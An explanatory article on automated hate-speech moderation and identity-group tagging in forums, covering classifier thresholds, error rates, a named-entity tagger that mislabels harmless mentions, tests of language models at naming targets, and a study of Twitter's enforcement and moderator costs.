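# Automated hate-speech moderation and identity tagging in public forums: what it reveals and whom it mislabels

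## What does automated hate-speech moderation do, and what does identity tagging add?

Automated hate-speech moderation uses software to find comments that attack people for who they are, and either act on them or pass them to a person who decides. News sites use it under their articles, video platforms under their videos, and forums on new posts. Many platforms adopted it in a hurry in the spring of 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. It costs less than human moderation and spares some people from looking at distressing material, which outsourced moderators do for as little as 1.80 US dollars an hour, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

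Automated hate-speech moderation relies on a classifier, a program that gives a text a label or a score, such as the likelihood that the text is hateful. Some tools add identity-group tagging, which marks the words in a comment that name an identity group ("gay", "Muslim", "disabled") and the category each word belongs to, such as religion or disability.

### Hate speech, toxicity and the mention of a group

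Three short comments are enough to keep the main ideas apart:

- "I am gay."
- "Gay people are disgusting."
- "Someone here wrote that 'gay people are disgusting', and nobody should have to read that."

Each of them contains an identity mention, which is any word or phrase that names an identity group, whatever the writer's attitude. Only "Gay people are disgusting" is hate speech, meaning speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. Gay people are its target, the person or group that a hateful text attacks. The comment that quotes the insult is counterspeech, meaning speech that answers or condemns hate, and it repeats the hateful words to do so. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this repetition. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement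 and a reply to it, the longest run of text the two shared averaged 3.44 words. A program that looks only at the words will therefore find a sizeable part of the insult in the reply. Similar trouble comes from reclaimed slurs, which are old insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride.

Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech because it includes any rude or disrespectful language. "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that closes on 31 December 2026. They found that researchers repeatedly asked questions about hate speech and answered them with toxicity scores, without mentioning the difference.

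People disagree about what counts as hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any attack on people, or pejorative language about them, based on who they are, but notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. The UN definition excludes remarks about states, religious leaders and articles of faith, so it does not cover "The Church's teaching on marriage is cruel". Datasets also use different definitions. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of moderation models, describes one under which men, white people and heterosexuals cannot be targets of hate. But the model instructions in *SPAR-Hate* (2026), a paper on finding hate speech in English and Chinese, give "The men where I live are trash" as an example of hate speech. Two classifiers can therefore label that sentence differently and both be correct under their own definitions.

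One way to draw these distinctions is to ask about each separately. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single question "is this hateful?" with ten, including whether the text refers to a protected group, whether it insults the group, and whether the writer endorses the insult or only quotes it. For a sentence explaining that a certain word is a slur, the answers would be that the text refers to a protected group but does not insult it.

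### One comment's path through a forum

Site rules generally allow for comments that quote an insult in order to condemn it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) cites Instagram's rules as of May 2024, under which the platform may allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it, if the person makes that intent clear. However, the classifier usually has only the text from which to judge intent.

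When a member posts a comment, the forum's software immediately sends the text to the classifier. Older classifiers learned from large sets of comments that people had labelled by hand, and they return scores between 0 and 1. Newer set-ups give the comment to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, along with written rules and a request for a verdict. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, has moved from the older method to the newer one. Its earlier plug-in scored each post on seven scales. Staff found that this worked for brands with no tolerance for rudeness but flagged too many posts in easy-going communities, so they planned to replace it with a prompt that each forum's administrators could rewrite. In the sample prompt in Discourse's setup guide, the model must answer either "toxic" or "positive", and choose "positive" when in doubt.

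An older classifier might give the comment a score of 0.85. That score has no effect until the forum picks a threshold above which the system acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an early guide to a comment system for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default for scores from Perspective API. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) found that a threshold of 0.20 worked best for a later version of the same service on its own collection of texts. A comment with a score of 0.5 would pass at a threshold of 0.8 but fail at 0.20. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores correspond neither to severity nor to the degree of agreement among the people who labelled the training data, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85 per cent of readers would object.

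A comment that scores below the threshold appears as usual. When a comment scored above it, Coral's early software warned the author that the comment might be toxic and let them reword it or post it unchanged. Coral explained in *toxic avenging*, a post about the feature, that each author got only one chance to reword a comment, to make the system harder to game. If the score was still too high, the comment went into a queue, where a moderator who could see the score made the final decision. The warning is little help to the member in this example, because the comment needs the quoted words to make its point.

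Other systems hold a comment without warning. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, a channel's owner can choose to hold no comments, potentially inappropriate ones, a broader range, or all of them. The public cannot see a held comment unless the owner approves it, and YouTube keeps it for up to 60 days. If the owner never reviews held comments, they are in practice removed. YouTube warns that the AI behind these settings may make mistakes.

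Discourse offers more options. A forum can queue a post for moderators and leave it in place, hide it at once, delete it, or delete it and silence its author, and it can send the author a private message about the flag. Besides hiding a post, a site can reduce its visibility by showing it lower in a feed or behind a click. A site can also take no automatic action and use the scores only for triage, to decide which posts human moderators look at first. OpenAI, which offers a free moderation model, advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that they may need to readjust any rule based on the scores when it upgrades the model.

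### Four kinds of output

What a moderator can do with a comment in the queue depends on what the software attaches to it.

The simplest output is a single score for the whole text, which lets moderators review the highest-scoring posts first. The score does not distinguish "You are an idiot" from "Gay people are disgusting". A single label can be even vaguer. Discourse's sample prompt lists ten grounds for "toxic", including hate speech, a condescending tone and off-topic advertising.

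An identity-attack score separates hostility over a protected characteristic from ordinary rudeness. Discourse's older plug-in included one among its seven scales. OpenAI uses separate categories, classifying abuse of chess players as harassment and abuse over caste or disability as hate. This distinction helps a moderator apply the right rule, but the moderator still has to read the comment to find out which group it concerns.

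Identity tagging adds a label naming the target. Atil and colleagues' collection has 24 possible values, among them "Muslim", "refugee" and "no target". With such labels, a moderator can pass anti-Muslim abuse to a colleague who knows its vocabulary, or notice when most of a week's abuse targets one group. Data for training a program to assign these labels is fairly scarce. Of the 42 dataset papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 14 required labellers to identify the target, and only three of those also included an instruction about intent and some context for each comment.

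Identity tags show where in a text groups are named. Take the comment "My Muslim neighbours are lovely, it's the gays I can't stand." A correct target label names gay people. A tagger marks "Muslim" as religion and "gays" as sexual orientation, so the moderator sees both groups and the words that name them. Carvallo, Quiroga and colleagues, who built such a tagger, argue in *Unveiling Social Media Comments with a Novel Named Entity Recognition System* (2024) that a label on a whole sentence cannot link an attack to particular words. Some hate speech names no group, which leaves a tagger very little to mark. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues quote one such sentence, which ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

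Here is what faultless software would return for the three comments:

| Output | "I am gay." | "Gay people are disgusting." | The comment quoting the insult to condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole text | low | high | low |
| Score for attacks on identity | low | high | low |
| Target label | none | gay people | none |
| Tags on words | "gay": sexual orientation | "gay people": sexual orientation | "gay people": sexual orientation |

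The tagger correctly gives all three comments the same kind of tag. A tag shows that a comment mentions a group, but not how the writer is using the mention, so the tag isn't enough by itself. *SPAR-Hate* instructs a model to give the target, the words about it, and a label of harmful or not harmful in one answer. For the comment about men, the answer is "men", "trash", and harmful. For a question about which dogs are the ugly ones with bloodshot eyes, the answer is "dogs", the description of them, and not harmful.

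### Counting the errors

Real software makes mistakes in two directions. A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags as hateful, such as "I am gay". A false negative is a hateful text that the system misses. Imagine a forum with 100 comments, 10 of them hateful, which tries the same classifier at two thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 6 | 9 |
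| Hateful, missed (false negatives) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 2 | 9 |
| Harmless, left alone | 88 | 81 |
| Precision | 6 of 8 = 75% | 9 of 18 = 50% |
| Recall | 6 of 10 = 60% | 9 of 10 = 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful comments that the system flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches three more hateful comments but wrongly flags seven more harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the forum needs a better classifier to reduce both.

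Precision also depends on how common hate is. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the same 10 hateful comments appear among 990 harmless ones instead of 90, the classifier still catches nine of them. It also still flags a tenth of the harmless comments, which is now 99, so precision falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. Abuse can be far more common in test collections: 48 per cent of the texts that Atil and colleagues' annotators labelled are toxic. Precision will be much lower on a forum where abuse is rare than on such a collection.

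Totals can also hide whose comments are mislabelled. Suppose that 12 of the 90 harmless comments in the table name an identity group, and that these 12 include six of the nine false positives at the lower threshold. The overall false-positive rate is 10 per cent, but it is 50 per cent for harmless comments that name a group and about 4 per cent (three in 78) for the others. An identity-swap test is a quick way to look for this pattern. The tester changes only the group named in a sentence, say from "I am gay" to "I am straight", and checks whether the label or score changes.

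Supporters value tagging because it shows which groups a forum discusses and, together with scores, which groups are attacked there. Moderators can find hostile posts that name disabled people, and researchers can count them. The worry is that the same tags mark people for naming their own identity. Atil and colleagues' annotators recorded a group for harmless texts as well as toxic ones, so their "target" is often just the group a text is about. Half of the 521 texts under LGBTQ+ were not toxic, and neither were 70 per cent of the 412 under disability, in a collection that draws on datasets built to study abuse. A forum that treated identity words as a warning sign would be wrong about at least half of those texts. Jigsaw found this problem in its own early tests, where the sentence "I am a gay man" was rated toxic.

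## How does an identity-group tagger work, and how accurate is it?

An identity-group tagger adapts named entity recognition, a method for marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Carvallo and colleagues built theirs to cover religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender, but left out disability because they had too few labelled examples.

An identity-group tagger learns from sentences in which someone has already marked the words that name identity groups. The usual scheme gives every word one of three marks: B if it begins such a phrase, I if it continues one, and O if it lies outside. In "Gay people run the café", "Gay" gets a B, "people" gets an I, and the rest get an O. A tagger that also names the category adds it to the mark, so "Gay" becomes "B, sexual orientation". After enough examples, the tagger can predict the marks for new sentences. Carvallo and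 colleagues had no large collection of marked sentences, so they made one by combining two others.

### Making the training data

The HateNorm collection marks hateful words but has no group labels. Masud, Bedi and colleagues built it for *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (2022), to train software that rewrites hateful posts in milder words. They gathered 4,423 posts that earlier researchers had labelled hateful, and their annotators marked 5,732 phrases that carried the hate, averaging about three words each.

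The other collection came from Jigsaw and had the opposite gap. As Carvallo and colleagues describe it, human labellers had recorded which group each comment attacked but had not marked where in the comment the attack was. The team joined the two in five steps:

1. They trained a model on HateNorm to mark phrases, and ran it on the Jigsaw comments.
2. They trained a classifier on the Jigsaw comments to predict which group a text concerns.
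3. They gave this classifier each marked phrase and recorded the group it chose.
4. They kept a phrase only if that group matched the human label on the whole comment.
5. They reviewed the surviving phrases by hand, removed irrelevant words, and checked that each phrase named the right group in the context of an attack.

In an invented example, labellers have put the comment "Muslims should all be thrown out" under religion. If the HateNorm model marks "Muslims" and the classifier assigns that word to religion, the phrase goes into the new collection. If the model marks only "thrown out", the classifier has little evidence of which group the comment targets, and the comment will probably be left out.

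The matching and manual review had a lot to correct because HateNorm's annotators were marking hostility, not group names. In one of their examples, a post about women, they marked "Can't shoot them" but not the word "Women". Masud and colleagues' own phrase-marking model reached an F1 of only 0.62. (F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that stays close to the lower of the two.) Some of the hostility vocabulary remained in Carvallo and colleagues' collection. The most frequent words in its phrases include "gay", "Jewish" and "Latino", but also "racism", "homophobia", "terrorism" and "extremists". A tagger trained on these phrases may therefore put a sexual-orientation tag on someone who complains about homophobia.

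### The scores

The team trained and tested the final tagger on the roughly 80,700 phrases that the five steps produced. The stated total is 80,838, but the counts for the four groups add up to 80,738. Religion and ethnicity make up 88 per cent of the phrases. Precision and recall are calculated here from marked phrases, not whole comments.

| Group | Phrases in the collection | Phrases in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
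|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 41,002 | 2,139 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Ethnicity | 29,837 | 1,477 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sexual orientation | 5,144 | 244 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gender | 4,755 | 230 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All four | 80,738 | 4,090 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For religion, these figures mean that the tagger found roughly 1,480 of the 2,139 phrases, missed about 660, and wrongly marked about 470. Religion scored lowest despite having the most training examples. One possible reason is that the category mixes words that name a religion or its members, such as "Islam" and "Catholic", with words that fit it poorly, such as "Palestinians" and "extremists".

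The tagger's average F1 of 0.75 is respectable for such a task, but it was measured on a narrow kind of text. The same five steps produced both the training and test phrases. The test phrases come from comments that attack a group, and the HateNorm model, the classifier and the human labellers had agreed on them. The test therefore measures how well the tagger finds group names in abusive text. It contains no ordinary conversation, so it cannot measure how often the tagger marks harmless comments.

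### The comments on Facebook

Carvallo and colleagues tried the tagger on real comments from ABC News pages on Facebook. They searched for words such as "gender" and "religion" to find 20 news stories, five for each category, and collected the 3,736 comments underneath. The tagger marked gender in 145 comments, sexual orientation in 96, religion in 80 and ethnicity in 38. These 359 tags cover at most one comment in ten.

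How often the tagger marked a group depended heavily on the story's topic. It marked religion in 14 of the 28 comments on a story about the growth of Islam, and sexual orientation in 60 of the 398 comments on one about Florida's "Don't Say Gay" rules. Stories with more sexual-orientation tags also tended to have more shares, with a correlation of 0.56. This was the strongest of 12 such correlations, all from the same 20 stories, so it may be due to chance.

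One of the stories was about a museum in upstate New York that was showing homemade dolls of African American life. A reader commented, "This is a great exhibit! Black history is American history", and the tagger marked "Black" as ethnicity. The tag would be correct if the tool marked every mention of an ethnic group, but Carvallo and colleagues designed it to mark groups under attack, and they count the tag on this praise as a false positive. They also count as false positives the tags on "black American", in a comment that asks for more talk about creativity and African traditions, and on "brutality", which names no group. The tagger also wrongly tagged two harmless comments under the Florida story.

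Carvallo and colleagues looked closely at comments under three of the 20 stories and give no false positive rate, so it is unknown how common such mistakes are. They call the study exploratory because it covers one news source on one platform. They describe confusion between categories as negligible but give no figure, and one of their results casts doubt on this. Under the story about the dolls, the tagger marked gender in 26 comments and ethnicity in only 18, although the sample phrases listed for that story, "Hamas", "Hamas bombed" and "Jews", don't refer to gender.

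### Why it tagged praise

The error comes from the training data. Every post in HateNorm was hateful, the Jigsaw labels recorded attacks, and the reviewers checked that each phrase belonged to an attack. As a result, when "gay" or "Black" appeared in the training examples, it was nearly always a phrase to mark. The tagger had little chance to learn to recognize harmless mentions, and a program that marked "gay" wherever it appeared would have done well in both training and testing. Classifiers that score whole comments can learn a similar link between identity words and hate.

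Carvallo and colleagues propose adding examples from healthy conversations and replacing the tagger with a joint entity and relation tagging model, which marks the group, the attack and the relation between them. They point out that some abuse names the group and attacks it in separate words, while a slur does both in one word. Joint tagging suits the first kind because a program can mark each part and link them, as with "inflame" and "black people" in their example "inflame black people".

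Under this scheme, the comment about the exhibition would raise no alert because it mentions a group but contains no attack to link to it. In "My Muslim neighbours are lovely, it's the gays I can't stand", the program would mark two groups and one attack, and link the attack only to "the gays". The team has not yet built this version. It would need comments in which people had marked the attack and the link as well as the group, along with many harmless comments for contrast.

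### Other ways to label a target

Other researchers have asked people to label the target in different ways, and what a tagger can learn depends on those choices.

The simplest labelling scheme uses one label for the whole text, as in the collection by Atil and colleagues, which covers harmless texts too. Their annotators agreed better on the group (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on toxicity (0.56), so the group appears easier to judge, though annotators still disagreed about it. *THOS* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2023) labels 8,300 tweets with finer targets, such as a particular religion instead of religion in general. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian collection, gives target labels only to hateful tweets, so a program trained on those labels alone would have the same gap as Carvallo and colleagues' tagger. Political targets also account for 76 per cent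 of the hateful tweets, which leaves few examples for religion or ethnicity.

A second kind of label is the rationale, the words that led a person to call a text hateful. The best-known collection of rationales is HateXplain, which has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three paid workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, chose a target category, and highlighted the words they considered hateful. The highlighted words don't always include the group's name. *AEGIS* therefore trains its own model to mark harmful words and predict the groups mentioned as two separate tasks, to keep it from confusing them. The model is meant to help rewrite abusive text, and it discards any marked phrase shorter than two tokens (words or parts of words) because these tend to be errors. A tagger for group mentions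 could not use that rule without losing single-token names like "gay".

The closest match to the repair Carvallo and colleagues propose is a Chinese collection, *STATE ToxiCN* (Bai, 2025). Each of its 9,533 records, drawn from 8,029 posts, gives the target, the words about it, the attacked group, and whether the statement is hateful. About 3,500 of the records are not hateful, so a program can learn from harmless statements too. However, in *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025), one team entering a contest on this collection instructs a language model to produce a record for harmless text but write "non-hate" where the group would go. A friendly remark about gay people then shows the program what harmless text looks like but gives it no practice in naming the group.

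### Asking a language model to name the target

A forum can also ask a large language model whom a comment attacks, without collecting training data. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 248 comments and thread titles from banned Reddit forums. Three experts, by majority vote, found that 55 per cent of these targeted someone. GPT-3 flagged 75 per cent, wrongly including a remark about which version of the Boeing 747 serves as Air Force One.

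The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Where the experts and GPT-3 both saw targeting, their kappa was 0.66 for both sexual orientation and religion, but only 0.06 for gender and about zero for disability. The experts each marked disability as a target in about 21 items on average, and GPT-3 did so in one. GPT-3 agreed fairly well with the experts on which words named the target (0.68). Like Carvallo and colleagues' tagger, it was better at finding the words for a group than at deciding whether anyone was attacking it.

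A newer model and a simpler question improved agreement with the experts. *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) reused the same 248 items and asked GPT-4 only whether each one targeted someone. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.62, entirely because false alarms fell from 61 to 37. Further changes to the instructions and settings raised kappa to 0.66, but GPT-4 still flagged 27 of the 112 items that the experts considered harmless. Switching to the later GPT-4o with the same instructions made the results worse. Missed attacks rose from 16 to 41, so a forum would need to repeat its tests after any change of model. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.58, so some of the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of the question. When the task was only to spot offensive language, GPT-3's kappa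 with the experts was 0.88.

Small models trained for the task have kept up with much larger ones. Atil and colleagues compared language models with BERT, a much smaller model from 2018 that they trained on their own labelled texts. BERT chose the right group out of 24 options for 76 per cent of the test texts, GPT-4o for 75 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 74 per cent. A small Llama model was right for 48 per cent, or 64 per cent when its instructions included one similar example. In the version they published in July 2026, the trained models are still ahead. The gap was wider on the Chinese collection. *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another entry in the same contest, reports an average score of 15.6 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 35.4 for a far smaller model trained on the task.

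The more recent GPT-5.4 also had trouble copying out the exact words. *SPAR-Hate* tested it on 800 English tweets from the collection in *Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and North, 2023). Given a few examples, GPT-5.4 scored 39 out of 100 for marking the target and under 3 for getting the target, the words about it and the harmful-or-not label all correct together. The scoring is strict and gives no credit for finding the right target and label but copying a few words too many, a common error in the study's own system. These low scores are a reason not to use a language model for exact highlighting, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can identify the group a comment attacks.

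### One tool or two steps?

A forum can tag comments with a single tool that marks only groups under attack, as Carvallo and colleagues tried to do. Or it can combine a neutral mention tagger, which marks every group a comment names, with a separate classifier that decides whether the comment attacks any of them.

The single tool is simpler to run, and a moderator sees only the tags that matter. There is also some evidence that finding the target and the attack together is easier than finding the target alone. *Muted* (2023), a study of software that highlights offensive speech, found this with every model it tested. Its method located targets through the internal workings of a model built to detect offence, which may help explain why it worked very well when the target's name was itself an insult and worse when the name was neutral. In one case it marked "the rich white people" as a target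 although the human labellers had recorded none.

The two-step design has an advantage in training data. Annotators can mark group names in ordinary comments without deciding what the writer meant, and these comments show the mention tagger the many ways people use "gay" and "Black". The attack classifier still needs examples of abuse, but it can also learn from datasets in which no words are marked.

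The two steps also make mistakes easier to trace. When the single tool tags the comment about the dolls, its developers cannot tell whether it misread the word or the sentence. With separate steps, the tagger would correctly report "Black: ethnicity", so any false alarm would have to come from the attack classifier. Its developers could then run an identity-swap test on that classifier alone, which would be worthwhile because large language models do not treat all groups alike in this role. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was 95 to 97 per cent. Yet changing only the group in the hateful sentences changed the verdict for between 0.9 per cent of them (MiniMax) and 10.5 per cent (Hy4).

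Running a mention tagger before an attack classifier can also miss more hate than running the classifier alone. Suppose the tagger finds the group's name in 80 per cent of hateful comments, and the classifier is right about 90 per cent of the comments it receives. If it receives only tagged comments, the system catches 72 per cent of the hate. Comments with misspelt names, coded insults or attacks that name no group would never reach the classifier. Running the classifier on every comment avoids this problem, and the tags can then be used only to show the moderator which groups a comment names.

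This arrangement loses little accuracy, because the attack classifier seems to work about as well without the tags. Atil and colleagues told their models which group each text was about, in several different ways, and found no difference in how well the models detected toxicity. The tags are useful for sorting and checking comments, but a forum should not expect them to improve the verdicts.

*SPAR-Hate* offers some indirect support for dividing the work. Its system has a language model read each passage from three points of view in separate requests, then chooses among the answers. With GPT-5.4, this scored 15.8 for getting all three parts right, against 8.2 when one request combined the three points of view. However, the single request was better at identifying just the target, and separate requests took a lot of computation. With a smaller model on two graphics cards, the English run needed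 4,524 requests for the three points of view and took more than eight hours. Running a mention tagger and an attack classifier once each would take far less computation.

A neutral mention tagger with an attack classifier that reads every comment is therefore the better choice for most forums. Carvallo and colleagues' tool would also look more accurate as a mention tagger. They marked three of its tags wrong under the story about the dolls, but "Black" and "black American" would be correct as mentions, leaving only "brutality" as an error.

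## What do moderators gain from automatic scores and tags?

Moderators mostly gain time. Nobody can read every post on a large platform, so moderators use scores to choose which posts to read first, and tags may help them judge each post faster. How much time this saves depends on how rare hate speech is among ordinary posts. Most datasets can't be used to measure that, because their makers went looking for abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a full day of Twitter (now X) posts and checked how much of the hate speech later disappeared.

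### One day on Twitter

The team collected all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one 24-hour period in September 2022, about ten minutes after each was posted. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with extra samples from four countries where most tweets were in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the team used the majority label. "Offensive" meant abusive or profane language that doesn't attack a protected group. Agreement among the labellers was only moderate (kappa 0.50).

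On average across the eight languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11 per cent in Portuguese to 0.60 per cent in French. That comes to roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in these languages, about 11,000 of them violent. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one about every two days.

Five months later the team looked up the same tweets, and 80 per cent of the hateful ones were still online. The 20 per cent that had gone overstates what Twitter did, because it includes tweets that their authors deleted. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6 per cent. The same share of violent tweets had gone (12 of 60), but 56 per cent of scams and 50 per cent of adult content had disappeared. After the team allowed for differences between tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral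 tweets, and hateful tweets were at most about three points more likely.

Elon Musk bought Twitter a month after people posted these tweets, so the company had two managements during the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the earlier management, whose moderators stayed for about the first month, when most removals would normally happen. They also cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5 per cent of hateful content in 2021.

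### A good queue and a bad remover

The team tested whether software could have found the hate that Twitter left up. Of the existing classifiers they tried, Perspective API's identity-attack score did best in all eight languages, but no threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. They also used GPT-5.1, a late-2025 OpenAI model, to judge whether each tweet was hateful. It caught most of the hate but also flagged a great many harmless tweets.

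The most common false positives were rude tweets that attacked no group, which made up 38 per cent of the 0.5 per cent of tweets with the highest scores. Others quoted hate or made sense only in context. Simple word matching did no better. A search of the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that each called for killing or exterminating a group found 90 matches, of which only five were real calls for violence.

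However, the classifiers were good at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. On average, about 2,900 of every million posts are hateful, and moderators have time to read 32,000.

| | 32,000 posts picked at random | The 32,000 highest-scoring posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts found | 93 | 1,450 |
| Other posts read | 31,907 | 30,550 |
| Share of the queue that is hateful | 0.29% | 4.5% |
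| Hateful posts not reached | 2,807 | 1,450 |

The scores let moderators find hateful posts nearly 16 times as fast. To find 1,450 of them by reading at random, moderators would have to read 500,000 posts, which takes 5,000 hours at 100 posts an hour. With the sorted queue, it takes 320 hours.

If the forum instead removed the 32,000 highest-scoring posts automatically, it would delete 1,450 hateful posts and 30,550 others, or 21 wrong removals for every right one, and still leave half the hateful posts online. The scoring errors are the same in both cases, but a false positive in the queue takes a moderator about 36 seconds to review, while a false positive in automatic removal deletes a member's post. A queue is useful as long as hateful posts tend to score higher than others, but automatic removal requires nearly everything above the threshold to be hateful, which is very hard to achieve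 when other posts outnumber hateful ones by 344 to one.

The ranking is much weaker in some languages. The team measured it with average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of hateful tweets for a random one. The ranking scored 0.31 in French, roughly 50 times the random score, but 0.02 in Turkish, only about four times the random score.

Moderators also make mistakes, and because hateful posts are rare, most of their removals can be wrong. Suppose one moderator reads the sorted queue and correctly judges 90 per cent of the hateful posts and 90 per cent of the others. That moderator removes 1,305 hateful posts and 3,055 others, so seven removals in ten are wrong. If three such moderators judge each post separately and the majority decides, they are right 97 per cent of the time. They remove 1,409 hateful posts and 855 others, so most removals are correct.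 The real gain would be smaller, because moderators tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous posts.

### What enough moderators would cost

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind to see how many moderators Twitter would have needed. The simulated queue ranked tweets by hate score and by engagement, meaning the likes, replies, retweets and quotes each tweet had collected in its first ten minutes. They made these assumptions:

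- Three moderators review each tweet, and each gets through 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day, every day of the year.
- English-language moderators earn 20 US dollars an hour, and others earn the equivalent in local purchasing power, down to 4.53 dollars for Arabic.
- Thirty-one per cent of Twitter's moderators work on hate speech, which was its share of human moderation decisions in 2024.
- Moderators recognise every hateful tweet in their queue and act before more people see it.

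The staff Twitter reported in an October 2023 filing would have prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Protection was fairly good in English, French and German, but there was almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows how many staff would be needed to do much better in all eight languages, and their cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

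| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of all hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is cheaper than finding every one, because most reach few people. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11 per cent drew 80 per cent of the reactions. For English alone, preventing 80 per cent of this engagement would cost 1.3 per cent of revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act.

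Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They call their cost estimates an upper bound because three reviews per tweet is more than platforms usually pay for. But other assumptions make the costs too low. The estimates leave out managers, training and equipment, and real moderators would miss some of the hate they read. The simulation also overstates how much engagement is prevented, because it includes the ten minutes of engagement that the ranking needs as data.

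Their conclusion is convincing for English and German, where the cost would stay modest even if it doubled, but less so for Arabic. Preventing most of the engagement required roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the scores rank Arabic tweets poorly. Better classifiers would save a great deal of money in some languages.

### What tags add to a score

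A score puts a post in the moderator's queue but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether an explanation helps. They asked 25 professional moderators from Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the general rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags on specific words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags marked "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

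The general rule made no difference to speed, but the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post from an average of 18.14 seconds, or 7.4 per cent. On a queue of 32,000 posts, that is about 12 hours out of 161. With the tags, nine of the 25 moderators became faster, 13 did not change significantly and three became slower. All three slower moderators had seen the tagged posts first, so some of their delay may come from getting used to unfamiliar material. Of all the moderators, 84 per cent preferred the tags to the general rule, and 60 per cent said they used the tags consistently, compared with 8 per cent for the rule.

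These moderators also took only 18 seconds a post, so they would get through almost 200 an hour. That is the fastest rate Tonneau and colleagues considered, and it halves their cost estimate. But the Snapchat moderators judged each post alone, and without explanations their agreement with the dataset's labels ranged from 73 to 92 per cent.

The saving might be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, people wrote the tags used in the experiment, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 of only 53 per cent. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately put wrong explanations on a tenth of the posts, and the moderators who noticed complained. A real tool would have made many more mistakes. Second, 90 per cent of the posts in the experiment broke the rules. In the queue of 32,000 above, fewer than 5 per cent would, so most tags would appear on posts that a moderator should leave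 alone. A tag that marks a group's name would help a moderator only if it made a harmless mention quicker to recognise, which the experiment did not test separately.

### Do moderators defer to a wrong flag?

A human check would add little if moderators simply accepted the software's output, but the Snapchat experiment gives some reason to think they don't. Moderators were told that every post had been reported as potentially harmful, though a tenth of the posts broke no rule. Their accuracy on those posts did not change significantly when the posts came with an explanation, nor did their accuracy on hateful posts when the explanation was wrong.

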